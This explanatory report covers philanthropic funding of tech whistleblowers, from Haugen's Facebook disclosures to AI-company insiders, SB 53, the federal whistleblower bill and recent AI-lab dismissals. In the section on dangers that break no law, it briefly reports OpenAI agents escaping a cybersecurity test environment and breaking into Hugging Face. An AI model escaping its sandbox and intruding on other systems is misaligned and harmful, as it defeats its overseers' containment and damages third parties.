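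Both organizations were open about what they wanted. In *New evidence of Facebook harms must lead to greater oversight*, Luminate called for strict rules on all the big platforms and said it had spent years funding research and public campaigns on the subject. It rejected regulating "one kind of speech or another" and asked for rules on how platforms design their products and make money. Omidyar Network complained in its statement that large technology companies had too much influence and too little oversight. It also said whistleblowers had confirmed a "nagging feeling" that the companies knew about the harm they caused (quoted in Lawler, 2021, *eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar is backing the Facebook whistleblower*).

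Luminate only partly answered the charge of censorship. A rule on product design doesn't have to ban any opinion. But Luminate also wanted platforms to have less incentive to amplify "harmful content", and somebody would have to decide what counts as harmful.

The funding does not affect whether the documents are genuine. Facebook's employees wrote them before Luminate was involved, and the company disputed Haugen's interpretation without calling them forgeries. Money can still influence which documents reach the public first and which lawmakers hear about them. *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, a law review article, describes whistleblowers' disclosures as selective and incomplete, but still significant as long as companies face no thorough transparency rules. A reader who suspects that Haugen's selection was one-sided would learn more by asking Facebook for the rest of the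 research than by examining her travel expenses.

Some of Haugen's critics had funders too. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from large technology companies, called her "a very effective activist" and not a real whistleblower, according to ITIF's *Frances Haugen or How to Make a Career as a Whistleblower* (2021). The distinction is not very useful, because a person can be both. Haugen reported what she believed was wrongdoing to a regulator and then campaigned for new laws.

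### Whose warnings get heard

Money probably made the most difference to how many people listened. The Conversationalist (2021) noted that of two former Facebook employees who came forward that year, one became an international star and the other remained almost unknown. In its statement, Luminate said it had learned from Haugen, Ozoma, Sophie Zhang, Timnit Gebru and Yaël Eisenstat that large technology companies must be more transparent.

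Civil society groups had a similar problem. On December 8, 2021, a month after the Brussels hearing, several of them wrote to Haugen to ask for a dialogue. In the letter, which ARTICLE 19 (2021) published, they said they had been denouncing the same business practices for years. Haugen had already met ministers and regulators by the time they wrote.

Haugen also had advantages besides funding. No previous Facebook whistleblower had left with so much material, and she was a trained debater who could explain it. Vigjilenca Abazi of the Government Accountability Project said that lawmakers prefer corporate whistleblowers to people like Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the National Security Agency, because "then the government is not the bad guy". These advantages would have helped Haugen without a donor, but a worker with equally good evidence and no publicist could easily have received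 much less attention. Luminate backed someone who was already famous, which did nothing to correct that.

### Her effect on European and British law

Haugen cannot have caused either the EU's Digital Services Act or the UK's Online Safety Bill. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, in December 2020, the same month Haugen decided to act. The UK government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, and a parliamentary committee was already examining it when she arrived in London. UK Parliament's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021) records her evidence as the committee's eleventh session.

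Haugen could still influence the amendments. Her presentation in Brussels would "feed into the work of the committee" before it voted, according to the European Parliament's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testifies in Parliament on 8 November*. She was also in touch with two of the members negotiating the act, Alexandra Geese and Christel Schaldemose, who was the Parliament's lead negotiator. They considered the leaks important enough to publish *Joint statement Alexandra Geese/Christel Schaldemose on the relevance of the Facebook leaks*.

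It is much harder to trace any particular clause to her. The Commission's draft already included rules on algorithmic transparency, one of her main themes. She most likely gave lawmakers who wanted strict rules better evidence against Facebook's objections. The EU adopted its law in October 2022, and the British bill became law a year later.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed her evidence but was wary of her policy advice. EDRi's *Platform Regulation* (2021) argued that her ideas for Europe reflected her career at Silicon Valley's huge centralized platforms and her background in data science rather than public policy. That caution is fair with any whistleblower, because inside knowledge of a company doesn't settle policy questions. Someone who knows how Facebook ranks posts is a good witness on ranking, but that knowledge doesn't show whether Europe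 should make giant platforms safer or help smaller rivals replace them.

The United States had no comparable bill close to passing. Haugen asked for a federal agency to oversee social media algorithms, but earlier Facebook scandals had produced outrage and no new policy. The effect on business was also unclear. TIME said her disclosures had started a decline in Facebook's share price, while Axios reported at the start of November that advertisers, users and investors seemed "unfazed".

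### Research inside Meta

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, two former researchers at Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021), testified to the Senate in 2025. Sattizahn (2025) said that Meta had responded to Haugen's disclosures by tightening its control over internal research instead of dealing with the harm.

The researchers' main example came from interviews in Germany, where their team heard about sexual harm to a child under 13. In written answers after the hearing, Sattizahn said the team learned of it with the mother's consent, without interviewing the child or collecting anything that could identify the child. He said Meta erased the material because it was "too risky" to keep.

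Meta rejected this account. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the company stood by its research team's work and was dismayed by "mischaracterizations" of it. Savage (2025) answered, "We are the research team in question and we are not mischaracterizing." Lever also said there had been "no blanket prohibition" on research about children under 13, though a company can discourage a great deal of research without one. Meta did not directly deny the events in Germany, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with US and European privacy law, which requires companies to delete young children's data collected without a parent's consent. That explanation does not fit if the mother consented, as the researchers say she did.

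Sattizahn's evidence does not show that Haugen was the only cause. He also described Facebook, apparently before her disclosures, shutting down efforts to detect harm while his team worked on features to increase engagement, such as a prayer-hands reaction. Even so, her leak gave Meta a clear reason to produce less research that could embarrass it. If other companies cut such research for the same reason, future whistleblowers will have less to reveal.

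Luminate had already suggested a partial remedy in October 2021, which was to require companies to report data on their products' effects instead of relying on whistleblowers for it. The Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to give approved researchers access to data. It does not require companies to conduct interviews like those in Germany or to keep records of them.

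## What has this support meant inside AI companies?

Omidyar's money has a much weaker connection to AI companies than to the Facebook disclosures. Omidyar Network has funded one group that now gives AI insiders legal and financial help. The other links are people who worked on the Tech Worker Handbook, or the example Frances Haugen set. There seems to be no public case of an AI whistleblower relying on an Omidyar grant.

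### Who now helps AI insiders

The direct funding went to The Signals Network, which wrote the Handbook's legal guide. Its *Donors and Financials* lists Omidyar Network among ten institutional supporters but gives no amounts, dates or purposes, so the money may have been for the Handbook itself. According to AIWI's *The Signals Network*, about a third of the group's roughly 40 cases in the past year were in tech, but that figure does not separate AI companies from other tech companies.

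The Signals Network can pay for lawyers, therapy, security and living expenses during a case. This support resembles the relief fund that Ifeoma Ozoma proposed to Omidyar Network in 2021, though there is no evidence that the firm's money went into it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000, so a $2,500 stipend from the Coworker Solidarity Fund would cover an eighth of the lowest estimate.

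Some of the people behind Psst, a nonprofit founded in 2024, also helped with the Handbook. Its co-founder Amber Scorah co-wrote the media guide. The other founders, Jennifer Gibson and Rebecca Petras, came from The Signals Network, where Gibson ran the whistleblower protection program. Psst's *About Us* lists Mary Inman, one of the lawyers thanked in the Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*, as a founding board member. She is probably the clearest link between the Handbook and AI whistleblowing. But she had already represented whistleblowers for more than 20 years when the Handbook came out, so her expertise did not come from Omidyar Network's support.

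Psst tries to connect workers who have related concerns, which the Handbook mostly leaves to the individual. Gibson had seen three whistleblowers at Meta, each with part of the same story, take their evidence to different outsiders, and the story never came out. Psst therefore runs an online deposit box called the Safe. A worker can speak to a lawyer at once or, as TIME explained, ask Psst to do nothing unless someone else reports a similar concern. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch. Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

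Psst has no known grant from Omidyar Network or Luminate. CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025) reported that its seed money came from the Silicon Valley Community Fund and from individuals whom the founders declined to name. Omidyar Network's published technology grants end in early 2024, before Psst existed, so a grant to Psst would not appear among them. Psst did not meet the full disclosure standard that Ozoma set for the Handbook, although it asks workers to trust it with much more.

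The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has the weakest link to this support, which is that it presents Haugen's case as a model for AI insiders to study. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, two former tech entrepreneurs, lead the project, which began in early 2024 as OAISIS and is hosted by the German nonprofit Whistleblower-Netzwerk. AIWI does not name its funders in its account of itself, and no Omidyar or Luminate grant to it has surfaced. Whistleblower-Netzwerk also belongs to the international network that helped tech workers write the Handbook's first-person stories, but that connection is through membership rather than a grant.

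Nobody appears to have produced an AI edition of the Handbook, although its license would allow one. Contributors to the original included people who knew AI companies, such as Jack Poulson, a research scientist in Google's AI division who resigned because he believed the company was retreating from its human rights commitments.

### Omidyar Network's own AI spending

Much of Omidyar Network's visible spending on AI accountability has gone to journalists. Since 2023, its Reporters in Residence program has given freelancers a monthly stipend and travel money. By October 2025, it had supported more than 24 people, including Garrison Lovely, who covers AI companies. That month, Omidyar Network (2025) added a Tech Journalism Fund, which offers U.S.-based journalists $5,000 to $25,000 for a single reporting project. Grants can pay for travel, fact-checking, records requests and reporting time.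 Recipients keep editorial control and must credit the fund.

The firm has also joined two broader efforts that were not specifically about whistleblowing. In November 2023 it was one of ten foundations that together pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and in October 2025 it joined Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition. In Europe, The Omidyar Group has an initiative called the AI Collaborative, whose policy director endorsed pooled philanthropy in the European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024*.

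Omidyar's funding of journalism has revived the argument over donor influence. *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026), from the conservative site BizPac Review, objected to Omidyar money behind a Guardian series on AI and work. The Guardian replied that the series was "fully and completely editorially independent" of its funders. The complaint resembles Glenn Greenwald's about The Intercept. Such worries are a good reason for the rule that journalists must credit the fund.

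A reporting grant can help a source indirectly, because AI companies have sometimes yielded to publicity when no law forced them to. The grant cannot, however, pay the source's legal bills.

### Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI is the best-known example. When he left his research job there in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Refusing put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Replacing that equity would take 800 Coworker stipends, so donors have little hope of offsetting this kind of pressure with cash.

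California's Silenced No More Act was little help to Kokotajlo because it covers only unlawful acts, and he wanted to criticize how OpenAI handled risks that mostly involved nothing unlawful.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws focus on illegal activity. They asked AI companies to:

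- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff criticize risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

AIWI credits Kokotajlo's disclosure, the letter and a complaint to the SEC with ending restrictive non-disparagement agreements at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from these agreements in May, before the letter appeared, and the threat to people's equity had embarrassed the company by then. The letter may therefore have had little to do with the change at OpenAI. It probably did more to shape the laws that followed.

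There is no evidence that Omidyar Network or Luminate funded Kokotajlo or the letter. The closest personal link is Lawrence Lessig, who helped both Haugen and OpenAI employees. He had no known Omidyar funding for that work.

### A danger that breaks no law

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand. Suppose she worked in California, and that running the test broke neither the law nor any safety promise the company had published. The Handbook's main routes would have served her unevenly:

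| Route | What still helps | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | She can discuss the test in confidence | With no award in prospect, a lawyer paid from winnings has little reason to take the case |
| Colleagues or a union | Others can confirm the danger and raise it with her | US labor law mainly protects joint action over working conditions |
| SEC | It can act if the company misled investors | A dangerous test is not in itself a securities violation |
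| Congress | A member can question the company | Private-sector workers have no general protection for such reports |
| Reporter | Publicity can force a quick response | Her NDA may still apply, and she could lose her job |

A lawyer is the best place for an AI insider to start, and the options for legal help have improved since 2021. The Signals Network, Psst and LASST all offer insiders free legal advice and can help with costs. LASST specializes in AI safety, but it pays only legal expenses and only in US cases.

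Google DeepMind staff in Britain are testing the union route, also over conduct that may be entirely legal. In May 2026, they asked the company to recognize two unions, partly to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using their technology. Members of one of the unions, the Communication Workers Union, had voted 98 percent in favor, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Staff once had more influence without a union. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2018 a petition by thousands of Google employees and several resignations led the company to abandon a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Current and former employees told the magazine that this influence had since eroded.

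Her legal protection also depends on which state she works in. New York protects private-sector workers who report some public dangers even if no law has been broken, but most states do not.

### SB 53 and the federal bill

California tried to fill part of this gap with SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced "frontier" AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further:

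| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Frontier AI developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | AI workers more generally |
| Which risks | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law |
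| Recipients | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can investigate | Managers, federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Remedy | Court orders to stop retaliation, and legal fees for workers who win | A Labor Department complaint, then court if needed, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not yet law in August 2026 |

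SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee in the example needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists. A break-in at one company would probably not qualify unless she could explain how it might lead to something far worse. If she worked on the product and had no responsibility for risk, this part of the law would not cover her. The federal bill would probably protect her in both situations, provided she took her warning to an official and not to a newspaper.

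SB 53 does have some useful provisions. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on how the company is responding to a report. If a worker shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Motive is often the hardest part of a retaliation case to prove. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

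Critics say that California conceded too much before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Earlier versions included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks, but the final law covers only employees.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to set basic guardrails without holding back innovation. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, so a narrower law may have been the only option. The law also covers the people most likely to see alarming test results. But the critics have the stronger argument on eligibility. A security engineer or a contractor can come across the same results by accident, and a worker should not have to guess whether her job description qualifies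 before she reports a danger.

Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time explicitly covering contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also praised its ban on making workers agree to private arbitration before a dispute arises. Neither version had become law when they wrote on August 20. Koch, one of the three writers, runs AIWI, which campaigns for such protections.

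### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

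All three dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. He told the Associated Press that the company had complained about how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes.

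The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the messages at issue, and the researchers' accounts describe three different situations. Koch, Scorah and the AI researcher Alex Turner pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that OpenAI's president had just signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with outside evaluators. Such a commitment does little good if staff cannot tell how much they may say to an evaluator. But a company can also have legitimate reasons to control which documents are shared outside it.

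The case exposes another gap in the law. The three might well have counted as covered employees under SB 53 because they were safety researchers. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers disclosures to private evaluators, which barely existed when the Handbook came out in 2021.

The only visible connection to the Handbook is Scorah's article, which is commentary rather than legal help. There is no evidence that an Omidyar-funded group advised or financially supported the three researchers.

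### Google's reversal

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She came to object to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Google has said this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses.

*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) described how Liguori first tried to change the company from inside. She wrote to her team asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles on internal channels. She said links containing the word "genocide" were removed for aggressive language. In April 2026 she and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against a classified deal with the Pentagon. Google signed it anyway, allowing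 the military to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose".

Liguori stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human". She then spoke publicly despite a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. She told Breese that she had been ready to lose her job, but that the risk of a lawsuit from Google was different.

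In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the change, and the timing supports that, although the union campaign was also putting pressure on Google. The promise is weaker than deleting the clause would be, and it does not allow former staff to publish Google's confidential documents. Google has also kept the military contracts.

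There is no clear evidence that Omidyar-funded help played a part. The Intercept, which published Liguori's interview with Biddle, was started with Omidyar's money, but that does not make its reporting Omidyar support for her. An indirect link through a legal group is harder to rule out. For example, the British legal nonprofit Foxglove has publicized a separate retaliation claim by a dismissed Google AI engineer, and general funding for such a group could help Google staff without the donor's name appearing in a case.
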